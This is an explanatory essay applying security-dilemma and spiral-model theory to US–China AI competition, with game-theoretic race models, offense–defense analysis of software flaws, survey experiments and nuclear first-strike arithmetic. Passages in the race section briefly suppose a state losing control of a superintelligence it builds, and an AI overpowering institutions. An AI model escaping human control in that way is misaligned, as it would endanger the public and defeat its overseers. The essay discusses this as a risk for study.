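# The security dilemma and the spiral model applied to AI competition

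## The theory: why states that want only security arm against each other

In international relations, a security dilemma is a situation in which many of the means a state uses to become safer make other states less safe. A government that fears invasion buys tanks. Its neighbor sees the tanks but can't tell that they were bought out of fear, so it buys tanks as well. Both end up poorer and no safer, though neither wanted anything the other had. Political scientists have argued for decades over how much of the First World War and the Cold War the idea explains. Many writers now apply it to the competition between the United States and China over artificial intelligence (AI), suspecting that each side is racing mainly because it expects the other to.

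The theory originally focused on security seekers, states that want to keep what they have and arm only out of fear. Greedy states, which want to expand even when they are safe, fit it less easily, and much of the later argument is about them.

### Anarchy and fear

Scholars describe international politics as anarchy, meaning that no authority above states can make and enforce laws. A state therefore has no court to turn to when a rival breaks a promise. The American political scientist Robert Jervis gave the theory its present form. *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) added that a state can be only partly reassured by a rival that has no hostile plans today, because leaders cannot bind their successors and new opportunities can change minds.

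Inside a country, people can protect themselves without threatening others, for example by putting bars on their windows. States have fewer such options. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy that could keep its shipping lanes open, and any navy strong enough for that could also raid a coast or cut off a rival's trade. When Germany built a large fleet, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, complained that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thought the British were half right. The German fleet was indeed a weapon against Britain, but the British often overlooked that German colonies and trade were already vulnerable to the British navy.

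The term "security dilemma" comes from John Herz, a German-born political scientist working in the United States. Herz (1950), in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, traced the problem to any setting in which groups live side by side without belonging to a higher unity. Each group fears attack and acquires power to escape the power of others. The others then feel less secure and prepare for the worst, and so "the vicious circle of security and power accumulation is on." Herz thought that human societies of all kinds, not only states, had faced this problem throughout history, and that the nuclear standoff was its extreme form.

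The English historian Herbert Butterfield reached an idea very similar to Herz's in *History and Human Relations* (1951). He called the condition "Hobbesian fear", after Thomas Hobbes, the philosopher who wrote about life without government. Each side knows that it means no harm, cannot feel the fear it causes in the other, and assumes that the other can see it is harmless. Each therefore mistakes the other's precautions for hostility. *'To Put Oneself into the Other Fellow's Place'* (Wheeler, 2008) describes how Butterfield and Herz disagreed about whether leaders and diplomats could overcome this mutual suspicion. Butterfield saw no prospect that they would. Herz thought that two adversaries could come to recognize each other's apparently hostile behavior as a defensive response to their own, and that knowledge of the security dilemma would help them do it.

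The end of the Cold War gives Herz some support. Booth and Wheeler (2008) argued in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma* that the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev could begin to wind the conflict down after 1985 because he came to see how Soviet forces threatened the West, and offered to remove the most threatening of them. This refutes the claim that no leader can enter into a rival's fear, but it does not show that the rival will reciprocate. Herz himself became less and less hopeful that the United States would act to ease the dilemma once the Cold War was over. Researchers have since run experiments to test whether taking the other side's perspective calms people.

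### The spiral model and the deterrence model

That rivals may arm out of fear suggests that a state should reassure them. The history of the 1930s suggests the opposite, and Jervis devoted a chapter of *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) to the conflict between these lessons. An unsigned teaching handout from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, presents his argument as two opposite mistakes.

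In the spiral model, one state threatens or punishes another, believing this will improve the other's behavior. The target becomes frightened or angry and more willing to fight. The first state concludes that it was too mild and punishes harder. Two sides with only minor differences can reach the brink of war this way, so the recommended policy is conciliation.

In the deterrence model, a state makes a concession, expecting gratitude or at least quiet, but the other side believes it won the concession by intimidation and makes larger demands. When the conceding state later changes course and gives warnings it intends to act on, the aggressor no longer believes them, pushes too far and sets off a war. The recommended policy is firmness from the start.

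Threats against a frightened state confirm its fears, while concessions to a greedy one encourage it to demand more and sometimes give it the resources to do so. British policy toward Germany between the wars is the standard example of the second mistake. Many British leaders believed that skillful conciliation could have prevented the First World War, so they treated Hitler as a man with limited and partly legitimate grievances. Jervis observed that this policy was well suited to a Germany content with its position, but it was a disaster with Hitler's Germany.

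He found the reverse error in the US Senate's 1949 hearings on the NATO treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson testified that the treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and that any nation claiming to be its target should remember the Biblical line about the guilty who flee when no one pursues them. A state that believes it is harmless, and that its rivals know this, will find it hard not to take their objections to its arms as proof that they are planning something.

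The handout suggests that a government deciding whether to make concessions should ask whether the other state is an aggressor and whether it sees itself as one. An aggressor that knows its own aims will take a concession as a sign of weakness. One that sincerely believes it is the injured party may be safer to appease, and the handout puts Kaiser Wilhelm II's Germany in this group. It also matters whether the demands are legitimate, whether the state making them is strong (a strong state is more likely to think its threats won any concession), and whether meeting the demands would help it take more. These are sensible questions, but a government in a security dilemma doesn't know the answer to the most important one, whether the other state is an aggressor.

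Outside observers also struggle to tell why a state acted. Jervis (2001) warned in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* that behavior alone rarely settles the question, since the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss. He looked for evidence in the archives that leaders deeply feared the other side was or would become aggressive, saw their own moves as protecting the existing order, and would have welcomed measures to stabilize it. He did not expect a clear verdict even with the archives open.

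Political scientist Stephen Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* distinguishes spirals caused by blunders from those caused by tragic circumstances. Leaders blunder when they wrongly expect threats to produce obedience, or when they fail to see what their rival considers vital. In 1950, for example, American forces approached the Yalu River without grasping how seriously China took their presence near its border. Better understanding can correct such mistakes. In a tragic spiral, nobody is mistaken. The state knows that its arms will frighten the other side and provoke a response, but it has no other way to protect itself. Better understanding helps much less here, because the circumstances themselves would have to change.

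Jervis later described something similar as a "deep" security dilemma. Both sides would give up the chance to expand in exchange for security, but technology, shifts in relative power or their own demanding standards of safety make security unattainable. In such a case, there are no missed opportunities for a radically better relationship.

### The price of trusting the wrong state

To work out which circumstances matter, Jervis used two simple games. The Stag Hunt comes from a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. If all the hunters stay at their posts, they catch a stag and eat well, but if one runs after a rabbit, the rest get nothing. In the version for states, each state most prefers mutual disarmament, then being armed while the others are disarmed, then an arms race, and finally being disarmed while the others are armed. No state would rather exploit the others than disarm with them, but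 the hunt can still fail because each hunter may doubt that the others will stay at their posts, or that they trust him to stay at his.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, a state's first choice is to be armed while its rival is not, and mutual restraint is second. If the game is played only once, arming is the better move whatever the other side does, so both states arm and get their third choice. Restraint can make sense only if they expect to play repeatedly, because arming now would then put future cooperation at risk.

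In both games the worst outcome is to cooperate alone, and Jervis thought that fear of this outcome drives the security dilemma more strongly than anything else. In an example that is not his, a state in a Stag Hunt values mutual restraint at 4, arming alone at 3, mutual arming at 2 and restraint alone at 1. If the state thinks its rival will show restraint with probability *p*, it expects 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) from restraint and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from arming, so restraint is the better choice once *p* exceeds one half. If restraint alone would mean conquest, worth −5 instead of 1, the threshold rises to seven eighths. The state would then arm against a rival it thinks 80 percent likely to show restraint, even though it is no greedier and values peace as much as before.

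States that can survive a mistake can therefore wait until a threat is clear. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was an island with stable politics and did not have to act until an aggressor revealed its intentions. Austria had strong neighbors on every side and feared that revolution abroad would spread to its own subjects, so it claimed a right to interfere in other countries' internal affairs. The American debate over the hydrogen bomb was also about whether the country could survive a mistake. Opponents of a crash program thought the US had a wide enough margin of safety to survive a Soviet lead. Its advocates answered that "catastrophe becomes all but certain" if the Soviets got the weapon first.

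Inspection cannot reveal what a rival will want in ten years, but it helps by giving warning, which limits the damage from having trusted the wrong state. Breaking one large bargain into many small ones has a similar effect, because a state gains little by cheating at any single step. Making a breakdown more damaging is a less reliable remedy. If both sides come to fear breakdown more than exploitation, the game turns into Chicken, in which the side that more convincingly threatens disaster gets its way.

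### Attack, defense and telling them apart

The argument so far assumes that other states' arms are a danger. Jervis argued that whether one state's security comes at another's expense depends on two variables.

The offense–defense balance is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending. It depends partly on cost, meaning whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. It also depends on timing, meaning whether it is better, with existing forces, to strike first or to absorb an attack. Cost mainly affects arms races, while timing affects crisis stability, the degree to which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. Scholars still dispute whether anyone can measure the balance, and this question becomes pressing for AI.

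An example shows how much depends on cost. Suppose one side adds 10 units of arms, and each side then responds in turn to the other's latest increase.

- If every response is half the previous increase, the additions run 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on. Their total converges on 10 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 20 units, about 13.3 for the side that began and 6.7 for its rival.
- If every response is 1.2 times the previous increase, the additions run 10, 12, 14.4, 17.28 and so on. The total reaches about 260 by the tenth addition and grows without limit.

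The first case matches Jervis's reasoning about a world that favors defense. In such a world, a small addition restores the rival's security, the first side's reply is smaller still, and the race settles down. The two sides need not respond at the same ratio, because whether the race ends depends on the product of their ratios. If the rival answers each increase with half as much and the first side replies with 1.5 times the rival's addition, each side's increase is three quarters of its previous one. The race still ends, but at 60 units instead of 20.

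Charles Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, noticed a gap in Jervis's account. A rival's response explains why a state loses the benefit of its first buildup, but not why the state should end up less safe than before it began. One possible explanation is that the rival now thinks the state is greedy, so it feels less secure and becomes harder to deter.

That inference depends on Jervis's other variable, distinguishability, which is how easily others can tell forces for defense from forces for attack. When the difference is visible, security seekers can recognize one another, an aggressor's purchases give warning, and a ban on weapons useful for attack is an obvious treaty to sign. But few weapons have only one use. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, joked that it depends which end of the weapon you are looking at. Anti-aircraft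 missiles look purely defensive, yet Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them. Fortifications can raise the same problem. Germany's foreign minister remarked in 1936 that once they kept France out of German territory, the countries of Central Europe would start to think differently about their foreign policies. Jervis still thought the distinction worth keeping, because a state that relied mostly on fixed fortifications would not be much of a menace.

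His clearest modern example was nuclear weapons. A land-based missile can retaliate against cities, but it can also destroy the other side's missiles in their silos, so its owner's intentions are hard to read. Submarine-launched missiles in the 1970s were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and they were not suited to attacking other submarines. So each side could build as many as it liked without weakening the other's ability to retaliate.

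Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defense look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Security seekers behave like aggressors. *Examples:* Europe before 1914, as its leaders understood it; land-based missiles that each carry several separately aimed warheads. | A security dilemma, but both sides may still be able to feel safe. *Examples:* most periods of history; well-protected land-based missiles with single warheads. |
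| **Attack and defense look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Aggressors give warning. *Example:* a hypothetical world of submarine-based missiles and very effective anti-submarine weapons. | Doubly stable. *Examples:* Europe before 1914, had its leaders understood their technology; submarine-based missiles that the other side cannot find. |

Europe before 1914 appears twice because its leaders' beliefs about war did not match the military facts. Prussia's quick victories under Bismarck had persuaded most governments that the attacker would win the next war too, so they rushed to mobilize when war seemed likely. In fact, trenches and machine guns heavily favored the defender. Jervis admitted that his theory does not easily explain why the same powers had not fought in a series of earlier crises.

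A larger submarine force becomes useful for coercion, and stops being plainly defensive, if governments treat the number of missiles as a sign of resolve or think they can fight a limited nuclear war. Jervis argued that governments partly create these beliefs themselves, and that the United States could weaken them by consistently saying that a nuclear war would get out of control.

### Later reformulations

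Glaser made the rival's motives an explicit part of the theory. He used "greedy" only for states that want to expand for reasons other than security, but allowed that a greedy state may also be insecure. He also objected to the idea that uncertain states assume the worst, because a buildup that reveals nothing about motives gives a rational rival no reason to change its mind.

Andrew Kydd's *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997) helped explain how a rational rival could change its mind about an arming state. If the rival thinks that state may already feel safe, it has grounds to read new arms as a sign of greed. Kydd later used the same logic in *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) to explain how a state can earn trust through costly signals, which are concessions that a security seeker would risk and a greedy state would refuse.

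Booth and Wheeler shifted attention from weapons to leaders' decisions. Leaders first face a dilemma of interpretation, whether another state's forces are meant for defense or attack, and then a dilemma of response, whether to deter that state or reassure it. They can never fully resolve the uncertainty behind either dilemma. When two states that want only security respond in ways that make both less safe, Booth and Wheeler call the result a "security paradox". They reserve "security dilemma" for the predicament leaders face beforehand.

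Shiping Tang proposed a stricter definition in *The Security Dilemma: A Conceptual Analysis* (2009). His definition requires anarchy, some accumulation of power that includes the means of attack, and no malign intent on either side. If one state intends to expand at the other's expense, their rivalry may still spiral, but Tang would not call it a security dilemma, even if both states are afraid.

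## Formal models and technical evidence: does AI favor attack or defense?

If Jervis was right, AI will worsen the security dilemma wherever it makes attack easier and lessen it wherever it makes defense easier. It is hard to find out which it does, because political scientists have not agreed on how to measure the offense–defense balance even for tanks.

### What the balance measures

Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and Can We Measure It?*, proposed measuring the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If it takes $3 billion of forces to beat $1 billion of defenses, the ratio is 3 and defense has the advantage. They treated the benefit of striking first separately, though Jervis had included it in the balance.

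Van Evera argued in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* (1998) that war is more likely when conquest is easy, and also when leaders merely believe it is. This belief matters for AI because a government that expects AI to disarm its rival may act on that expectation long before anyone can test it.

Jack Levy had already objected, in *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology* (1984), that the concept was too vague to support a theory. Some writers used it for the ease of taking territory, others for the features of particular weapons or the incentive to strike first, and a claim that holds for one meaning may fail for another. Sean Lynn-Jones answered in *Offense-Defense Theory and its Critics* (1995) that the theory needs a clearer definition but does not require sorting weapons into offensive and defensive kinds. He argued that analysts need only ask how much a state must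 invest in attack to overcome a given investment in defense.

A more basic challenge comes from structural realism, which explains state behavior mainly by anarchy and the distribution of power. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argued that great powers are always under the security dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete. On this view, evidence that AI favors defense would not stop the United States and China from competing over it. But competition can range from a modest buildup to a crash program. In Jervis's reasoning, the offense-defense balance affects how far a race goes before it settles down, and that can vary greatly even if Rosato is right that some race is nearly always under way.

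Levy's complaint is harder to answer, because "AI favors offense" could be a claim about hacking, drone swarms or missile defense, and it may be true for some of these but not others.

### Why the amount of effort matters

Lynn-Jones's definition implicitly assumes that if $3 million of attack just overcomes $1 million of defense, then $6 million just overcomes $2 million. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, showed why this can be false. A wall along half a border is nearly useless because the attacker can walk around it, while a wall twice as long may stop the attack altogether. France's Maginot Line had this weakness in 1940. It did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost.

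In their model of a ground invasion, growth in both armies first helps the attacker exploit gaps in the defense, then helps the defender close them. The front has ten places where the attacker might strike, the attacker needs twice the defender's local strength to break through, and neither side can usefully put more than one unit of force in one place. The defender cannot tell where the attack will come, so it spreads its army evenly, while the attacker concentrates. If each side has one unit, 0.8 units get through on average. With two or three units each, 1.2 get through. With four, 0.8 get through, and with five or more, none do.

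Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern in software. An attacker wants "zero days", flaws that the software's makers and users don't know about. Suppose a program has 10 flaws, and the attacker and defender each find any given flaw independently with probability *p*. The probability that only the attacker finds a given flaw is *p*(1 − *p*), so the expected number of such flaws is 10*p*(1 − *p*). The second column of the table follows from their model, and the other two columns are extensions of it.

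| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Expected flaws known only to the attacker | Chance of at least one such flaw | Expected usable flaws if the defender fixes only half its finds in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 61% | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 94% | 3.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 61% | 4.95 |

Better tools for both sides therefore hurt the defender until each side finds half the flaws, and help the defender after that. A defender that must prevent every break-in benefits only slowly. When both sides find 90 percent of the flaws, the attacker still has a better than even chance of knowing one that nobody else knows. That chance drops below 10 percent only when both sides find about 99 percent.

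The last column shows how much the result depends on patching. The basic model treats a flaw as harmless once the defender finds it, but real organizations take days or years to install a fix. If defenders fix a share *k* of the flaws they discover in time to prevent an attacker from using them, the expected number of usable flaws is 10*p*(1 − *kp*). As *p* rises toward 1, this number peaks and then falls only if *k* is more than one half. If *k* is lower, better discovery tools help the attacker at every value of *p*.

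The assumption of equal effort matters just as much. If the attacker independently finds 90 percent of ten flaws and the defender finds 50 percent, the attacker knows an average of 4.5 flaws that the defender doesn't. If the rates are reversed, the average is 0.5. Results for a state whose AI is a year ahead of its rival's may be far from the symmetrical curve.

Garfinkel and Dafoe listed three more simplifying assumptions: the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, no new flaws appear, and discoveries grow in proportion to effort until no flaws remain. If both sides use similar AI tools and so tend to find the same flaws, the defender gains. If programmers add flaws faster than anyone removes them, the phase that favors defense may never come. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued in 2005 that attackers rarely rediscover the flaws that defenders find. If so, real software is at the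 low end of the curve, where extra effort by both sides mostly helps attackers. But he was writing about flaws that people found mostly by hand.

Missile defense probably follows a different pattern, with more missiles getting through as both sides add weapons. Suppose a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile, each interceptor works 80 percent of the time, and every missile that gets past hits the ship. Ten missiles then produce two hits on average, and a hundred produce twenty. The defender could reverse this trend only by saturating the sky with so many interceptors that nothing could pass, and they would probably get in each other's way first. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought saturation was more plausible, though far from certain, for swarms of defensive drones, which can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn.

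Their shorter article, *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (2019), notes that attempts to predict shifts in the balance have often failed. It adds that the effect of an entirely new kind of force is harder to judge than the effect of more of an existing one, because armies learn the tactics by trial and error. AI may well bring both new kinds of force and more of the existing ones.

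### The cyber evidence of 2026

Two events in October 2026 bear on the software model, and they support different conclusions. On October 21 the maintainers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported that security researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models. Word leaked early. According to a TechTarget postmortem, many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By October 26, SC Media UK reported, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but there were no reports of mass attacks.

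In this case, the defenders found the flaws first but still had a difficult week, because sites remained vulnerable until the flaws were fixed. The absence of mass attacks suggests that enough sites patched the flaws or blocked access in time. It is weaker evidence that spies didn't exploit the flaws, since they would have done so quietly.

On October 22 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Anthropic's model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after patching bugs. Such proofs used to take an enormous amount of work. The one for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. A proof also changes the defender's task in a way the formal model leaves out. The defender can rule out a whole class of flaws rather than hunting for them one by one and hoping to reach 99 percent. This applies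 only to what the proof covers. One set of proofs, for example, shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size.

Neither event settles whether AI favors attack or defense between states. Both concern open-source code, where a fix or a proof protects American and Chinese users alike. An intelligence agency that finds a flaw can keep it secret, and its most valuable targets may be old or custom-built systems that no outside researcher has audited. States are also unlikely to be evenly matched, since the strongest models are often unreleased and available to few. A country with nearly perfect software would still face the threat of missiles.

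### The dangerous middle

Even a reliable measurement would not show by itself whether a shift toward offense makes states worse off. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, by Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack, and argues that welfare follows a U shape as offense gains the advantage. States do best when defense is strongly favored, because a few arms are enough to deter an attack. When offense is strongly favored, war is likely but tends to be small, quick and less destructive. States do worst in between, where they need large arsenals to keep the peace and the wars that do break out are longer and more destructive. The paper's examples include the World Wars and the Warring States periods of China and Japan.

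If this is right, AI could do harm by partly eroding a strong defensive advantage. A further shift toward offense might then help or hurt, depending on how bad a quick war would be. For states with nuclear weapons, the improvement on the offensive side of the U looks doubtful, because a quick war could be the most destructive of all.

### The payoffs of racing to superintelligence

Much of the fear of an AI race is about artificial superintelligence rather than hacking tools. Such AI would vastly outperform people at nearly every cognitive task, and some writers expect the first state to build it to dominate the rest. In that case, the balance between attack and defense matters less than what each state expects from winning the race, losing it or holding back.

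In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the assumptions behind the usual case for racing make racing dangerous. The case assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments know this. But a rival that knows this has a strong reason to attack the data centers before the project is finished. The advantage would also arrive suddenly, leaving little time to learn how to control the system, and a state that lost control of something stronger than any army would have destroyed its own security. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their country's institutions.

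Given these dangers, Katzke and Futerman concluded that each state would prefer mutual restraint to racing alone. They call this a "trust dilemma", another name for the Stag Hunt. Their illustration gives each state 10 for mutual restraint and 1 for mutual racing. The argument also requires that racing alone be worth more than restraint alone, say 2 against 0. (Their printed table reverses these two values.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival has more than a one-in-nine chance of doing the same.

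That is a low bar, but it comes from the payoffs they chose. Another of their examples ends in a race. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America does not. If a Chinese superintelligence would be as bad for the United States as losing control, a government that cares only about survival builds its own. A treaty would change that decision only if it cut the chance of China building one to below 10 percent.

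Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argued in November that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. By contrast, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, modeled a single round between the United States and China as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperation brought the most economic growth but each side's best move was to sabotage the other. A commentary from the Lowy Institute also disagreed with Martin and Kelly's conclusion, arguing that the rational move is to ignore the risk of extinction because the whole world shares it while the winner alone takes the prize. But a state that shares a catastrophe with everyone else still suffers all of its own part, so it can leave the risk out of its decision only if its rival will run the same risk whatever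 that state does.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reduced this disagreement to one inequality. Two states each choose a normal or an accelerated program to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. The first to get there receives *A* and the other receives *B*. If either one accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the added danger. A state that keeps to the normal program while its rival accelerates wins with probability *x*, which is less than one half. Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore brings an expected gain of

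(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*).

If this is more than *c*, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma and both accelerate. If it is less, mutual caution can last.

If *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.2, the gain is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, so caution is stable with a shared cost of 4 but not with a shared cost of 1. Mutual acceleration is stable in both cases, because once one state accelerates, both bear the danger, and the other only lowers its chance of winning by staying cautious. Martin and Kelly's conclusion therefore holds only if *c* is high enough and each state has some reason to expect the other's restraint.

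In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modeled a state that wins by racing as having a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure they drew from expert surveys, and a state that wins after pausing as having none. A state may then pause even though its rival races, because joining in would make it more likely that the winner is a state that raced.

The size of a lead also matters in their formulas. Let a safe win be worth 1 and *C* be the harm from losing control, and suppose the loser gets nothing and the stronger side usually wins. Two evenly matched states both race if *C* is below about 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9, mutual pausing and mutual racing can each last, and which one occurs depends on trust. Above 8.9, both pause regardless of trust. Now suppose one state is far enough ahead to win 88 percent of the time if both make the same choice.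 The laggard will join a pause only if *C* is above 3.6. With *C* at 2, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

This gives some support to an argument in Lawfare that a truce makes more sense the closer the contest is. Roussel and colleagues expected states to be most tempted to cut corners when they are evenly matched. In their formulas, parity makes a truce easier to keep but also makes a race harder to leave once both sides are in it. The laggard's reluctance fits Salib's warning in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

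The word "pause" is misleading in this model, though, because when both states pause, one of them still wins, but does so safely. This is closer to a careful race than to a moratorium in which nobody builds superintelligence, and a state that fears losing might value the two very differently.

These arguments for restraint all weaken if a government expects a lead that is both decisive and controllable. In Abraham and colleagues' inequality, a decisive lead raises *A* and lowers *B*. With *A* = 20 and *B* = 1, the gain from accelerating rises from 2.4 to 5.7, so a shared cost of 4 no longer deters the government. If the government is confident that it can control the system, *c* also falls.

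Katzke and Futerman would answer that such confidence is hard to justify. If rivals can steal the research, the lead will not last, and if they cannot, they have more reason to attack. The leader would avoid both problems only if its rivals did not realize what was at stake, could not detect the project, or still thought they could win. In that last case, the race is close and there is no time to spare for safety. This is a good argument against the belief, but a government may hold it anyway, and one such government is enough to start a race. Its rival may much prefer a truce but will see that its own restraint would not bring one.

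## Experiments and war games: misread intentions and faster crises

In the formal models, the modeler picks a number to represent a government's view of its rival. Survey experiments can show how people form such views, and war games can show how they act on them when a crisis leaves little time.

### How the Chinese and American publics read each other

Political scientists Joshua Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek ran parallel survey experiments in China and the United States for *Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking* (2024). In such experiments, researchers randomly vary the information or instructions respondents receive, so they can attribute differences in the answers to that variation. The results in both countries fitted the logic of the security dilemma. Kertzer has also said the pattern was especially strong among Chinese respondents, though the published abstract does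 not mention this.

The experiments also tested Herz's hope, which Butterfield did not share, that seeing the other side's view would help. Perspective-taking changed the policies that respondents favored, but often toward escalation. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek concluded that scholars had overstated its calming effect, and that it can backfire when people perceive a threat to their identity or goals. An American who seriously imagines Beijing's view of Taiwan may realize that the Chinese government is frightened, but also how badly it wants the island.

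Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, tested four other remedies on the Chinese and American publics, in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted respondents to think about the difference between offensive and defensive arms, economic interdependence, nuclear weapons, or how the dilemma affects both sides. None of these prompts easily reduced the sense of threat. But reminding people that some weapons are defensive doesn't make either country's weapons easier to tell apart, so the result is stronger evidence against public messaging as a remedy than against Jervis's argument.

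It is unclear which side is more likely to misread the other. *Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026) reviews experiments in which Americans explained behavior by a person's character and overlooked the circumstances, while East Asian participants considered both. Americans even assumed that paid speakers believed what they were paid to argue. If this habit carries over to judgments about states, Americans should be quick to read Chinese arms as evidence of aggressive aims rather than as a response to American arms. Kertzer's stronger results in China don't fit this prediction well. Abbe also cites a comparison across 12 cognitive tasks that found very few differences between the two countries.

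Ordinary citizens do not command armies, but they may make decisions more like leaders do than it seems. In 2022 Kertzer analyzed 162 pairs of experimental treatments, each tried on both political elites and ordinary citizens, and found that political scientists exaggerate how differently the two groups decide. Committees also do not reliably correct individual errors. In a later experiment by Kertzer and three colleagues, groups began with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and revised them less in response to new information.

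Public opinion can also constrain leaders. Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston surveyed people in China in 2015 about a leader who makes concessions in a territorial dispute. Approval rose when the leader cited the cost of conflict to China's development or accepted United Nations mediation. It fell, especially among nationalists, when the leader backed down under American military threats. Such threats could therefore make it harder for China's leaders to offer concessions, much as the spiral model predicts.

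Yoder and Haynes tested whether reassurance works by having people play a laboratory game in which they could signal good intentions by cooperating. The signals helped, but players cooperated less often than the formal theory predicted, and the results depended heavily on how much they trusted each other at the start.

### Less time to decide

Time pressure may also change which policy people choose. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer argue that intuition favors retaliation and the deterrence model, while careful thought tends toward diplomacy. Their evidence includes writings by American foreign policy officials during the Cold War and an experiment that put people under time pressure. If military AI speeds up crises, it could push officials toward firmness before they have learned anything new about the rival.

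In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that a race would accelerate the automation of warfare, leaving less time for decisions, and that governments might then delegate some of those decisions to AI, perhaps even the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Several governments have given assurances that humans will stay in control. But the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system was a precedent for automating a launch, and weaker states that are losing ground might find the idea attractive.

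AI also makes the balance of power harder to judge, because nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles. Two governments could each go to war expecting to win. One might enter a confrontation without knowing that the other had already hacked its forces.

The most serious fear is that AI could undermine secure second strike, a state's ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still retaliate. Some analysts worry that AI could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defense nearly perfect. A state that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to use its nuclear weapons before that happens.

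Suppose a government puts its losses at 100 if its rival strikes first, at 50 if it strikes first itself, and at zero if neither strikes. It should strike only if it thinks its rival is more than 50 percent likely to attack. If it believes that AI would let it destroy most of the rival's weapons, cutting its losses from striking first to 10, the threshold drops to 10 percent. The rival can do the same arithmetic, which gives each side more reason to expect an attack.

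In Quek's laboratory games, pairs of players with a nuclear option were mostly peaceful, even though striking first carried an advantage. Players used the option much more often when more than two of them had it. The result for pairs is mildly encouraging for a crisis between two powers, although laboratory players risk far less than states do.

### Fearon's reply

James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that AI could deliver a disarming strike. In his chapter in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, he argues that a state remains dangerous to invade as long as it can destroy some of the attacker's cities, and that it has many ways to keep that ability. It can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks and deploy decoys. A general can choose among attack plans by flipping a coin in private,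 which no AI could predict before the order goes out. If the rival's missile defenses became very good, the state could smuggle small nuclear devices into the rival's territory in advance. The attacker would need an enormous number of things to go right in an operation it could never test.

This is hard to do, as an example that is not Fearon's shows. Suppose a country has 40 hidden launchers and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of finding and destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 40 is only 13 percent, and on average two survive. Even at 99 percent per launcher, the attacker has a one-in-three chance of missing at least one. But a single new sensor could expose every launcher at once, so a country is safer with several different kinds of deterrent than with more of the same kind.

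Some of these countermeasures would frighten the other side. For example, few governments that found a nuclear device hidden in one of their cities would see it as defensive. Fearon concedes that if AI weakened today's deterrents, the arms racing needed to restore them could itself be dangerous. He thinks the larger threat is that AI will help individuals and small groups build weapons of mass destruction.

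Van Evera's point about beliefs applies here too. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume, and Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could lead a state to attack. Fearon's argument is therefore more convincing as advice to governments than as a prediction of what they will do. Leaders who accept it have less reason to panic, but others may not have heard it or may not believe it.

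### Would faster progress help?

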